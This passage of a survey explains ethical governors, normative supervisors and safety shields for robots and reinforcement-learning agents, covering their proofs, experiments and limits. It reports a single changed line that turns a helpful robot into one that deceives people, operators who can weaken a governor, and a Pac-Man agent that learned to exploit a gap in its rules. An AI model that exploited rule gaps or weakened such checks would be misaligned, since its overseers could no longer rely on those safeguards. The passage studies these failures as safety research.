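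Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, turned the design into a general "Ethical Layer" for existing robots. One module generates possible actions, including some that the robot's own controller has not proposed. A second predicts their outcomes, a third evaluates those outcomes against ethical rules, and a fourth can explain the choice to people nearby. Unlike Arkin's governor, this layer can enforce an action as well as prohibit one. Vanderelst and Winfield keep the layer separate partly so that engineers can inspect it, and perhaps formally verify it, without analysing the rest of the robot.

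### What a model checker proved

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, attempted that verification with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a formula holds in all of them. Model checking needs a finite number of situations, which a physical arena does not provide. They therefore rewrote the governor in a small language of their own and put it in a five-by-five grid that contained a robot, two people and a central hole. The robot could reach any square in one move, and at each step each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

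In this grid they proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because in some positions the hole lies between the robot and a person. They did prove that if the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in. This result does not cover cases where the robot believes it has no safe path. In a probabilistic version of the check, the first person never fell, but the second fell with probability 0.71875. The robot always began by moving to the corner nearest its goal, and from there the hole was in the way.

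They also tested the governor with no grid at all. It had to choose among four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄, and each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the person or the robot falls in the hole, or the person or the robot has a collision. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, and the model checker covered them all. One of the theorems was that, in every case,

selected(a₁) ∧ predicted(a₁, person in hole) → predicted(a₂, person in hole) ∧ predicted(a₃, person in hole) ∧ predicted(a₄, person in hole)

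The theorem means that the governor never selects an action that it predicts will let the person fall unless it predicts the same of every other action. Similar theorems covered the other outcomes and confirmed that the person's safety takes priority over the robot's.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the grid, but it covers only what the simulator predicts. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the person will stop at the edge, she can fall even though the theorem holds. The proof also applies to the rewritten governor, not to the program that ran on the wheeled robots, which added up weighted scores instead of applying the priorities in order. Dennis and colleagues note that because the governor simulates one action at a time, it cannot tell when an action leads to a situation with only bad options. Shields address that problem by looking many steps ahead.

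### A governor with a language model inside

In the governors so far, people wrote the rules and a program applied them. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control in Autonomous Robotic Manipulation*, replace the written rules with a learned judgement. Their governor reads a text description of the task that a robot arm is about to do. DistilBERT, a small language model, estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe, after training on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The governor then computes a risk score:

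R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U is the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the larger of its two class probabilities, and V is the variance of those probabilities. If R is below a set threshold, the arm does the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

With only two classes, safe and unsafe, the last two terms add no information beyond p, because U and V both depend on p alone. A little algebra shows that R rises whenever p does, so comparing R with a threshold gives the same decisions as comparing p with a different threshold.

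On validation data, the model correctly classified 1,173 acceptable cases and 866 unsafe ones. It raised 324 false alarms and passed 419 unsafe cases as acceptable. Its accuracy was 73 per cent, but it missed about a third of the unsafe cases, which matters more for a safety filter. The model was also memorising its training sentences. Its error measure fell from 0.62 to below 0.05 on those sentences, but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on validation data. The missed unsafe cases outnumbered the false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the results as consistent with a conservative safety filter.

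The robot arm tests were simulations in which the governor received written task descriptions. A sentence such as "put the knife in the drawer" doesn't show whether someone's hand is in the drawer, and the paper leaves such hazards to other safety systems. The paper also promises symbolic reasoning about obligations, but the published algorithm's only logical rule is the comparison with the threshold. That leaves no norm to inspect and nothing a model checker could use to prove a theorem like the one above.

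### Whose interests does a governor serve?

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) argues that the name "governor" is misleading. Nobody who runs a steam engine wants it to race out of control, so Watt's governor involved no conflict of interest. An army that installs an ethical governor also wants to win, and the governor hinders that. Matthias also argues that morality depends on conscience and dissent, so it isn't a matter of correcting deviations from a reference value. He criticizes the design for failing to distinguish moral rules from laws and rules of engagement, and for settling ethical questions out of public view.

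In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias gave the example of the rules of engagement for Kosovo, which Arkin had cited as a model. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects, while another makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets. Matthias reads the second as covering civilian airliners too, which would contradict the first. He says that rules that contradict each other cannot be binding instructions for a machine.

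Arkin's governor can handle this example because it tests prohibitions first. If its designers enter the protection of civilians as a prohibition, that overrides the permission to attack aircraft, provided the system recognises the airliner as civilian. Arkin and colleagues have also partly answered the charge of confusing law with morality. They now score legal compliance separately from ethical considerations that go beyond it, such as honour and the long-term effects on a population.

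The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. In the 2009 design, the active switch on each constraint also lets operators override it, and the certainty thresholds are set for each mission. A military that finds the governor inconvenient can therefore weaken it without changing the logic, and every proof about the logic will still hold. The best reply is that this objection concerns who controls the rules and who may read them, and a separate rule layer at least gives outsiders specific rules to read. Matthias's own conditions in the interview are consistent with this reply, since he asks for code that the public can inspect, democratic control, and moral modules designed by independent third parties. As for dissent, a governor can block an attack that breaks its rules, but it cannot detect that one of the rules is wrong.

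### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that an Ethical Layer can easily be made to act against the person it protects. One small humanoid robot played a person choosing between two buttons, one with a reward and the other with a penalty. A second robot had information about which was which. It could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button, and its Ethical Layer predicted where both robots would end up after each action.

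The layer scored each outcome for the person with

q_person = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is her predicted final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. The score is close to 0 if she ends up on that button and close to 1 if she ends up a metre away. The same formula gave a score for the robot, q_robot. A single line of code then decided what the layer would maximise:

- q = q_person gave a helpful robot, which pointed to the right button whenever the person headed for the wrong one.
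- q = q_robot gave a competitive robot, which walked to the right button itself and sometimes blocked her way.
- q = −q_person gave an aggressive robot, which pointed to the wrong button whenever she headed for the right one.

Vanderelst and Winfield say the result is hardly surprising, because helping someone and harming her take the same knowledge of what she wants and how she will react. At first, Winfield replied to the worry about hacking in *The dark side of ethical robots* by arguing that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that a robot could check its ethical rules with a secure server before using them. But by the final version of their paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all. They feared dishonest manufacturers, users who could adjust the settings and, above all, hackers who might turn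 a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), on the site Robohub, Winfield confirmed that he had changed his mind.

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) reply in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that machines without ethical reasoning can also be hacked, so leaving it out doesn't solve the problem. Vanderelst and Winfield had anticipated this reply, arguing that an explicitly ethical robot is easier to turn into a weapon because a few rules control all its behaviour. But a few rules are also easier to inspect and protect than a large control program, and an attacker who can rewrite the rule layer may be able to rewrite the controller too.

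The damage a corrupted layer can do depends on its powers. The aggressive robot could mislead the person because its layer predicted her reactions and could make the robot act on those predictions. If someone reversed the tests in Arkin's governor, it would let unlawful attacks through and block lawful ones, but it still could not start an attack that the control software had not proposed. The delivery robot's filter, which removes forbidden actions from a list, is more dangerous because it can force the robot to take a harmful action. If its test were reversed, it would remove "wait" and "reverse" and leave only "forward", so the robot would have to drive at the person on the crossing.

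## A deontic theorem prover in the loop of a learning agent

Arkin's governor had obligations in name only. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) put a prover for defeasible deontic logic into the control loop of an agent that had already learned its task. The supervisor can handle exceptions and duties that arise after a breach, and it leaves the learned policy unchanged. The team tested it on Pac-Man, most extensively in the 2022 study by Neufeld and colleagues.

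In the game, Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells. It earns 10 points for each food pellet it eats and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses one point per move. Two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random and end the game if they catch it. When Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared", and it can eat them for 200 points each. The team added a norm that forbids eating ghosts. The best possible score is 2,170 points, or 1,370 if Pac-Man never eats a ghost.

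### From positions to permitted moves

The norm forbids eating ghosts, but the agent has no action called "eat". It can only go north, south, east or west, or stop. Before each move, the supervisor receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the moves available. It turns these into a defeasible theory. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, at column 2, row 5. Slightly simplified, the theory includes:

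- facts: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5), scared
- ban: ⇒ O(¬eat)
- range: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) → north_range
- link: scared, north_range, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north)

The ghost is in range because it is one cell away from where a move north would end, so the two could meet there. The link rule is deliberately strict and treats any move that might end in eating a ghost as eating one, even though the ghost may move elsewhere. The prover, SPINdle, derives O(¬north) from these rules. The supervisor then deletes "north" from the list, and the policy picks the remaining move with the highest Q.

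For the delivery robot at the crossing, the program added an action to the facts and checked for a breach. The 2022 supervisor instead checks whether the prover can prove that the action is forbidden, so each link rule has to let the prover derive a prohibition on the concrete move from the prohibition on the abstract act. Link rules can also form a chain. In one test, Neufeld replaced the ban with a duty to be benevolent, and added that eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which counts as not being benevolent. The agent behaved exactly as it had under the ban.

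### When every move is forbidden

In one position from the supervisor's game log, a scared ghost is directly east of Pac-Man and the other is just around a corner to the north-west. Pac-Man can go east, go west or stop. Going east runs into the first ghost, and stopping lets that ghost step onto Pac-Man's cell. Going west could lead Pac-Man into the second ghost. The prover derives that all three actions are forbidden.

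The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each move a, it adds O(a) to the theory, as if the move were obligatory, and runs the prover again. SPINdle logs which rules applied and which lost to a conflicting conclusion, and the supervisor computes

score(a) = rules applied − rules defeated

It passes the highest-scoring move to the policy, or all the tied moves if several share the top score. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicting commands in the Vedas and preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

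In the trapped position, each move defeats one prohibition, so all three are equally bad and the policy chooses among them by expected points. Neufeld and colleagues then added a duty after a breach, modelled on the gentle murder puzzle. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still:

eat ⇒ O(stop)

The table counts only the ban and this new duty, since the other rules don't change the comparison.

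| Move | Score without the duty | Score with the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | −1 (ban defeated) | 1 − 1 = 0 (duty applied, ban defeated) |
| East | −1 (ban defeated) | −2 (both defeated) |
| West | −1 (ban defeated) | −2 (both defeated) |

When the duty applies, the supervisor returns only "stop". It still records a violation, but Pac-Man commits it in the way the second norm requires.

The score counts rules, so it depends on how many rules the author used to express each norm. Neufeld exploited this by adding a second ban that covered only blue ghosts, so eating a blue one broke two rules. Over 1,000 games, the agent ate about 34 orange ghosts and 2 blue ones, both when it had no orange alternative. But an author who accidentally writes the same duty twice also doubles its weight. Neufeld also could not prove in general that the highest-scoring move breaks the fewest norms, because that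 depends on how the author writes the link rules. To add the duty to stand still, for instance, the team had to rewrite the links so that an obligation to move onto a ghost implied an obligation to eat it.

### A thousand games

For the main tests, the team trained agents on 250 games and tested them on 1,000. One policy, called "hungry", learned to chase scared ghosts. Another, called "safe", learned from data that did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it avoided both.

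| Rules | Policy | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average prover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hungry | 1.74 | 90.9% | No prover |
| Ban on eating ghosts | Hungry | 0.043 | 90.7% | 1.1 ms |
| None | Safe | 0.067 | 90.5% | No prover |
| Ban on eating ghosts | Safe | 0.020 | 91.4% | 1.1 ms |
| Ban on eating blue ghosts only | Hungry | 0.79, all orange | 89.3% | Not reported |
| Ban plus cautious rules | Hungry | 0 | 13.9% | Not reported |
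| Ban plus over-cautious rules | Hungry | 0 | 0% | Not reported |

The ban cut the hungry agent's total from about 1,740 ghosts to 43, and the agent won almost exactly as many games as before. Its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210 because it could no longer collect points for ghosts. With the same ban and supervisor, the safe agent ate fewer than half as many ghosts as the hungry one, because the hungry policy walked into traps more often.

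In a miniature maze with a single ghost, however, Neufeld found that the ban eliminated ghost-eating but reduced wins from 68.5 to 46.6 per cent, probably because the small maze had few safe places to go.

Short tests can also be misleading. In the 2021 experiments, a hungry agent under the ban ate no ghosts in 100 games. At the rate in the later tests, one breach in every 23 games, it would have eaten about four. The comparison isn't exact because the 2021 agent had trained on fewer games, but 100 games without a breach are weak evidence about a breach this infrequent.

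The prover averaged 1.1 milliseconds per check on an ordinary laptop because the theories were small. The supervisor generates only the range and link rules that the current positions require, so a theory rarely had more than 50 rules. The slowest ordinary check took 97 milliseconds. The supervisor is slowest when the agent is trapped, because scoring the lesser evil requires a separate run for every move. This scoring took 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 at most. The Pac-Man game pauses until the supervisor finishes, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about a metre and a half in 114 milliseconds.

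### Breaches that the rules did not prevent

In the logs, whenever an agent ate a ghost under the full ban, it had no compliant move. Usually it was in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on either side. Once in 2,000 games, a ghost trapped it in a dead end. Neufeld and colleagues proved that these are the only two kinds of trap in this maze, because two ghosts cannot block a junction with three or more exits. The proof assumes that one ghost can block only one exit, which is reasonable in narrow corridors.

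The supervisor therefore correctly classified the breach as unavoidable at the time it checked, but the breach may have been avoidable ten moves earlier, when the policy sent the agent down the corridor. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car that turns into a one-way street leading to a private road. At the end of the street, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally.

A different kind of breach appeared in a 100-game test of the rule that protected only blue ghosts. The agent ate one blue ghost, but the log recorded no breach. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The game makes ghosts scared as soon as Pac-Man reaches the pellet, and then determines which eats the other. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost was not yet scared, so no link rule applied and the move was legal. The prover's facts were true and its derivation was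 correct, but the rules wrongly assumed that a ghost's state would not change during a move.

The team then added a norm against entering marked danger cells when a ghost was near, and the agent ate no blue ghosts in another 100 games. The longer tests can't confirm that the new norm was responsible, because the better-trained agents in those tests ate no blue ghosts even without it. The gap in the rules still mattered, because when Neufeld later ran the supervisor during training in the miniature maze, the agent learned to bring about this situation on purpose.

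### A policy that does not know its rules

The cautious rule set was meant to prevent traps by keeping Pac-Man off the power pellets, so that no ghost would become scared. The agent ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9 per cent of its games, even though Pac-Man can clear the maze and win without power pellets.

Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons. First, the forbidden cells created new dead ends where ordinary, dangerous ghosts could corner Pac-Man, because the supervisor blocked escape across a power pellet even when the alternative was losing the game. Second, the policy had learned to play without the rule. It kept ranking the move onto the pellet highest, the supervisor kept removing that move, and the next best move was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man then stood still until the ghosts' positions changed enough to alter the ranking, or until one of them ate it.

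The delivery robot could get stuck in the same way. Waiting at the kerb is worth 16 points because, under the policy, the robot rolls forward a second later. Suppose the town bans robots from crossings during school hours, so "forward" is now forbidden. Adding this norm to a file takes one line, but it doesn't change the policy's estimates, so waiting is still worth 16 points and reversing only 15. The values are the same a second later, so the robot stands at the kerb until school is over, even if there is a bridge around the corner.

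The over-cautious rules went further and closed off three-by-four-cell blocks of the maze around the power pellets. Some of the food was inside those blocks, so Pac-Man could not win without breaking a norm, and it lost all 1,000 games. The supervisor gives norms absolute priority over the task and has no way to flag a rule set that makes the task impossible.

### A breach that licensed more

Some tests included explicit permissions. Under a rule set called "all-or-nothing", Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once it has eaten one it may eat any others for the rest of the game. The supervisor needs a memory for this, so after the first breach it keeps the fact "violated" in every later theory. A defeater then cancels the ban:

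violated ⇝ O(eat)

In 1,000 games, the agent committed 55 breaches and ate 97 ghosts. Each game could contain only one breach, so the other 42 ghosts were legal. In a narrower version, called "switch", a breach lifted the ban only for ghosts of the same colour. The agent in that version committed 57 breaches and ate 68 ghosts.

The agent ate more ghosts because the filter no longer stopped it after a breach. The increase in breaches, from about 43 under the plain ban, is harder to explain, since the new permission takes effect only after a breach and so should not make the first one more likely. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the increase to learning. They argue that under the plain ban, the agent was rewarded for eating ghosts too rarely for this to affect its policy much. Under the new permission, a breach allowed the agent to earn further rewards, which changed its policy so that it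 more often got into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. They suggest withholding the reward for any outcome that results from a breach.

The data give this explanation little support. The difference between 43 and 55 could be chance, since two runs with the same underlying rate would typically differ by about ten. The two permissive rule sets also don't fit the expected pattern. "All-or-nothing" allowed almost four times as many extra ghosts as "switch", and therefore much more reward, yet it led to two fewer breaches.

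A later experiment in Neufeld's dissertation supports the same conclusion. Running the supervisor during training as well as in the tests must have greatly reduced the number of ghosts the agent ate while learning. Under the plain ban, that agent then ate 42 ghosts in 1,000 games, while the agent trained without the supervisor ate 43. These tests don't show that the permission caused more first breaches. The proposed effect could still be real in other settings, and withholding rewards for breaches is a sensible precaution.

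### What violation counting repaired

When Neufeld first used the supervisor to penalise an agent during training, every forbidden action incurred the same penalty. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, showed how this fails with the merchant from the temporal-logic tests. The merchant must cross a bandit area to leave home, and once attacked, it can fight or surrender its goods. Its duty after a breach is to surrender them. Both actions received the same penalty, but fighting let the merchant keep its goods, so it learned to fight.

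The repair starts with the broader definition of a breach used for the crossing, and the program now counts the breaches that each action produces. Fighting now produces two breaches, being in the bandit area and failing to negotiate, while surrendering the goods produces only the first. The trained agent chooses its action in three steps:

1. It keeps the actions with the best long-run compliance, meaning the fewest expected future steps that involve a breach, with later steps counting for less.
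2. Among these, it keeps the actions with the fewest breaches now.
3. Among these, it takes the one with the highest expected reward for the task.

With this procedure, the merchant crossed the bandit area and surrendered its goods, as the norms require.

The new definition also fixed a problem with duties that an agent can fulfil in several ways. Suppose both singing and handing over the goods count as negotiating. The old supervisor needed link rules that passed the obligation to negotiate down to concrete actions, which made both actions obligatory. Since the agent can do only one thing at a time, each obligation also forbade the other action, and the theory became inconsistent. Under the new definition, either action makes "negotiate" provable, so either is compliant.

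Because the agent puts long-run compliance first, it may break a norm it could have kept. On a map with four bandit areas, the merchant voluntarily entered the second one because the way around it led through two more. This kept the total number of breaches down, but the run-time supervisor would not have allowed it. Whether this is an improvement depends on the norm, since a landowner, for example, may not accept a trespass on her field because it prevented two on someone else's.

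The long-run measure adds one for each step that involves a breach, however many norms the agent breaks in that step. An agent choosing between breaking five norms at once and breaking one norm on each of the next two steps would therefore normally break the five. The number of norms broken matters only when actions tie on long-run compliance. Exact ties occur in the merchant's small world, but they would probably be rare in a larger one, where the agent has to rely on noisy estimates.

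The 2024 paper also describes a faster way to train the agent. A program can run the prover once for every combination of relevant labels and actions, and store the breach counts in a table called a normative filter. Building the merchant's filter took 484 milliseconds, and using it in place of the prover cut training time by more than 99 per cent. The table doubles with each additional label in the rules, so the method works best for small rule sets.

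Neither the filter nor the new definition lets the supervisor handle deadlines, such as the delivery robot's sixty seconds to report a collision.

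## Shields that look ahead before permitting an act

The normative supervisor let Pac-Man walk into corridors where two ghosts could trap it, because it checked only whether the next move broke a rule. A shield also checks what could happen after that move. The strictest kind permits a move only if the agent can keep obeying the rules afterwards, however its environment behaves.

### A trap on the traffic island

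Suppose the delivery robot's crossing has a narrow island in the middle. The robot reaches the island in one step and the far side in the next. It must not enter either half while a person is on that half. It also must not stand still on the island while a person is on either half, because it would be in the way.

The near half is empty, so a one-step check lets the robot roll onto the island. Then people step off both kerbs, leaving the robot with no permitted option. It may not go forward or back because both halves are occupied, and it may not stay on the island.

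Alshiekh and colleagues find such traps in advance by treating the robot's situation as a game against its environment. The method has four steps:

1. A program turns the rules into an automaton, which reads the labels and the robot's action at each step and enters an error state when the robot breaks a rule.
2. An engineer writes a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes what the environment can do. It may be coarse, but it must include everything that could really happen.
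3. The program combines the two into a game. At each turn, the environment picks the labels and then the robot picks an action. The robot loses if it reaches the error state.
4. The program works backwards from the error state. A position is lost if the environment can pick labels for which every action leads to a lost position. When the program finds no more lost positions, the remaining ones form the winning region, W.

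The shield permits only the actions that stay inside this region:

permitted(g, l) = {a : next(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Here g is the current position in the game, l is the set of labels just observed, and next(g, l, a) is the position that follows action a.

For the island, suppose each half of the crossing is clear, occupied, or about to be occupied because someone is standing at its edge. A clear half can have someone at its edge one step later, but it cannot be occupied that soon. The robot is either at the kerb or on the island, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 situations. The only hopeless one is when the robot is on the island and both halves are occupied. The shield therefore stops the robot from moving onto the island, or staying on it, when neither half is clear, because both could be occupied one step later. In every other situation the robot still has a safe move, since it can always wait at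 the kerb and can leave the island by at least one half.

These are some of the decisions for a robot at the kerb:

| Near half | Far half | One-step check | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Occupied | May go | May go |
| Someone at the edge | Clear | May go | May go |
| Someone at the edge | Someone at the edge | May go | Must wait |
| Someone at the edge | Occupied | May go | Must wait |

The result depends heavily on the abstraction. If the abstraction had only the conditions "empty" and "occupied", people could appear on both halves at any step, and every trip onto the island might end in the trap. The shield would then keep the robot at the kerb permanently, which would prevent it from breaking any rules but also from delivering parcels.

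The backward search can also cover several steps. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank. The program solved a game with 602 positions and produced a shield that blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. That limit isn't written in any rule but follows from the capacity, the three-second rule and the flow rates.

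### What the theorem guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the abstraction is correct, that the learner can observe both its own state and the shield's, and that the agent starts inside the winning region. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent never breaks the specification, and that the shield always leaves it at least one action and blocks no action unnecessarily.

"Unnecessarily" has a narrow meaning here. For every blocked action, the proof constructs an environment that is consistent with the abstraction and all observations so far, and in which the action creates a real chance of a breach whatever the agent does afterwards. The actual environment may be much safer, and the shield that keeps the robot at the kerb permanently still satisfies the theorem.

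The learner has to observe the shield's state because the permitted actions can depend on the past. In the tank, whether the valve may close depends on how long it has been open. When the learner observes the shield's state, the shield and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so algorithms that converge on such processes still converge.

Once events contradict the abstraction, the shield may stop restricting the agent. If the construction merges all such cases into one "paradise" position, the shield permits every action from then on, because the system has won the game. If a burst pipe added three litres to the tank in a second, this shield would stop restricting the valve just when an overflow had become more likely. An engineer can add a fallback for this case, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

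### Filtering the menu or correcting the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it limits the actions the policy can choose from, and post-posed if it replaces unsafe actions the policy has chosen. A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a limited set of actions, while a post-posed shield also works with a policy that has finished training.

When a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, the trainer can also penalize the rejected action or assign it the reward that the replacement earned. The second option does not train the policy to stop proposing unsafe actions, so the policy comes to depend on the shield.

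Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In a small grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for unsafe proposals found the best route; agents that submitted a single action or received penalties found worse ones.

Computing the shields took two seconds or less in the grid, driving and tank experiments. A simulated car with a shield never crashed while learning to drive around a block, whereas one without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shielded agent scored about as well as the unshielded one and never broke the two rules about when to surface. The policy received only screen images, but the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore didn't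 test what happens when the labels are wrong.

### Shields that accept some risk

A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to a breach, however unlikely. On a busy street, that may leave nothing. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare the risks of the available actions. For each action a, a model checker computes val(a), the lowest probability of a breach that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The lowest of these values is optval, the risk of the safest action. The shield permits a if

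δ · val(a) ≤ optval

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5 it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one.

Suppose δ is 0.5, so the shield blocks any action more than twice as risky as the safest one available. At the kerb, waiting carries a 0.1 per cent risk and rolling forward 0.5 per cent, so the shield blocks rolling forward. Later, the robot's only two moves carry risks of 30 and 50 per cent, and the shield permits both. A relative rule can therefore allow a much larger risk than one it blocked earlier, but it always permits the safest action, so the agent never runs out of moves.

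The rule also has a problem with accumulated risk. Each val(a) assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on, but the policy may take another chance at the next step, and the shield may permit that too. The same is true of a fixed limit on each decision. If a policy takes a 1 per cent risk at each of 100 independent decisions, the probability of at least one breach is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

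Keeping the total risk at 1 per cent would limit each decision to a risk of about 0.01 per cent. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to a breach with high probability. They considered setting a fixed limit on each action's risk, assuming the worst that the agent might do afterwards. This would bound the total risk, but it could leave the agent with no permitted action.

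### Limiting the total risk

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show the problem with an agent that passes through three stages. The last carries an unavoidable 10 per cent risk of disaster. At each of the first two, the agent can take a shortcut with a 10 per cent risk or a detour with none. If the limit on total risk is 20 per cent, one shortcut is acceptable because it brings the total to 19 per cent, but two bring it to 27.1 per cent. Jansen's rule with δ = 0.5 permits both, because at each stage it compares half the total risk of taking the shortcut, 9.5 per cent, with the 10 per cent risk that remains after the detour. The result does not depend on whether the agent has already taken a shortcut, although that determines whether a second one is acceptable.

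An obvious fix is to give the agent a risk budget. Heck and colleagues define an "optimistic" shield that adds up the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching it. The budget is the limit minus the unavoidable risk, here 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. The first shortcut adds 19 − 10 = 9 points. The second adds 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points, which would bring the total to 17.1, so the shield blocks it.

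But a budget of this kind covers only the path the agent takes. Suppose a dispatcher tosses a coin to decide which of two streets to send the delivery robot down. In either street, careful driving never causes a breach and reckless driving always does. The limit on the probability of a breach is 50 per cent, so a policy that is reckless in only one street stays within it, but a policy that is reckless in both does not. On any one trip, the shield observes the policy's behaviour in only one street, so it cannot distinguish between these two cases when the robot drives recklessly. If it permits reckless driving in both streets, it fails to enforce the limit, but if it blocks reckless driving in either one, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

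Heck and colleagues prove that this obstacle is general. For every limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, there is a five-state model in which no shield can keep every policy within the limit without changing some policy that already complies. When the limit is zero, the strict shield keeps every policy within it and leaves compliant policies unchanged.

The optimistic shield fails in the two streets because reckless driving in either one uses 50 points, which just fits the budget. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the street not taken, so it blocks reckless driving in both. It always enforces the limit, but in the experiments it permitted no more than a zero-risk shield did. "Saturated" shields fall between the two. They enforce the limit, and permitting any further policy would break it. One such shield would allow reckless driving only in the first street, and another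 only in the second. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one street over the other.

Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes one directly. They work towards one by starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions and adding permissions. Their program takes choices one at a time from a log of the agent's behaviour and calculates the worst total risk the shield would allow if it also permitted that choice. It keeps the permission if the total stays within the limit. The order matters because a useless permission granted early can leave too little room under the limit for a better one. The program can also do this while the agent is running, but only between episodes, because updating the shield after every step could let an unsafe policy through.

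The table gives some of their results for agents that pursue their task and ignore safety. The "fixed margin" shield is a variant of Jansen's rule that uses a difference in risk instead of a ratio. "Permitted" is the share of actions the shield allowed.

| Task | Limit | Risk with no shield | Zero-risk shield: permitted | Fixed margin: risk, permitted | Built from a log: risk, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
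| Serving requests on a battery | 5% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 5.0%, 84.8% |
| Delivery drone, small map | 20% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Delivery drone, large map | 20% | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

In two of the tasks, the fixed-margin shield never intervened and the agent exceeded the limit. On the large drone map it did better than the log-built shield on both measures, but without a proof, nobody could have relied on that result in advance. The log-built shield stayed within every limit. It processed at least 1,600 queries a second in the speed tests but needed up to about 390 megabytes of extra memory.

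The impossibility proof applies to a filter over existing policies. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead changes the learning problem by adding safety information to the agent's states. Its central theorem shows that the best policy in this enlarged model is also the best of all safe policies, so the agent loses only the reward that the safety limit itself rules out. Both methods assume known dynamics, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use estimates from data instead.

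### Small worlds and large ones

The number of states grows very quickly with the number of moving objects. Jansen and colleagues estimate that a full model of one Pac-Man maze would have about 10⁵⁰ states, largely because every food pellet can be present or eaten. Pellets don't affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, so the shield's model can leave them out, which reduces the number to about 10¹². That is still too many to check at once, so the researchers looked only ten steps ahead, analysed each position separately and ignored ghosts too far away to matter. Analysing the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

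The shield helped less as the mazes grew. Over 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84 per cent with the shield and 4 per cent without it. With two ghosts the figures were 40 and 4 per cent, and with three they were 7 and 1 per cent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games either way, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded.

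One of their shortcuts may have made this worse. The program calculates the risk from each ghost separately, then combines the results as if the risks were independent. But the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another. A corridor with a ghost at each end is the same kind of trap as the one on the island. Pac-Man could escape either ghost if it were alone, so the combined risk estimate can be low even when there is no way out.

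A shield can be useful without covering every position. Jansen and colleagues also simulated forklifts that share narrow warehouse corridors and one crowded exit. The learner completed 16 per cent of its runs without a shield, 31 per cent when a shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71 per cent when it covered the nearest eight. Shielding more crossings made little further difference.

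More recent experiments use simpler worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* extends MiniGrid, a popular set of grid environments, with slippery tiles and hostile characters. In its lava test, the agent had to reach a goal on a surface where it slipped sideways with probability 0.1. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for touching the lava. The researchers limited the permitted risk per action to 0.01 or 0.001 and averaged five training runs for each setting. With a shield at either limit, the agent kept its distance from the lava, earned high rewards early and, unlike the unshielded agent, committed only a few violations.

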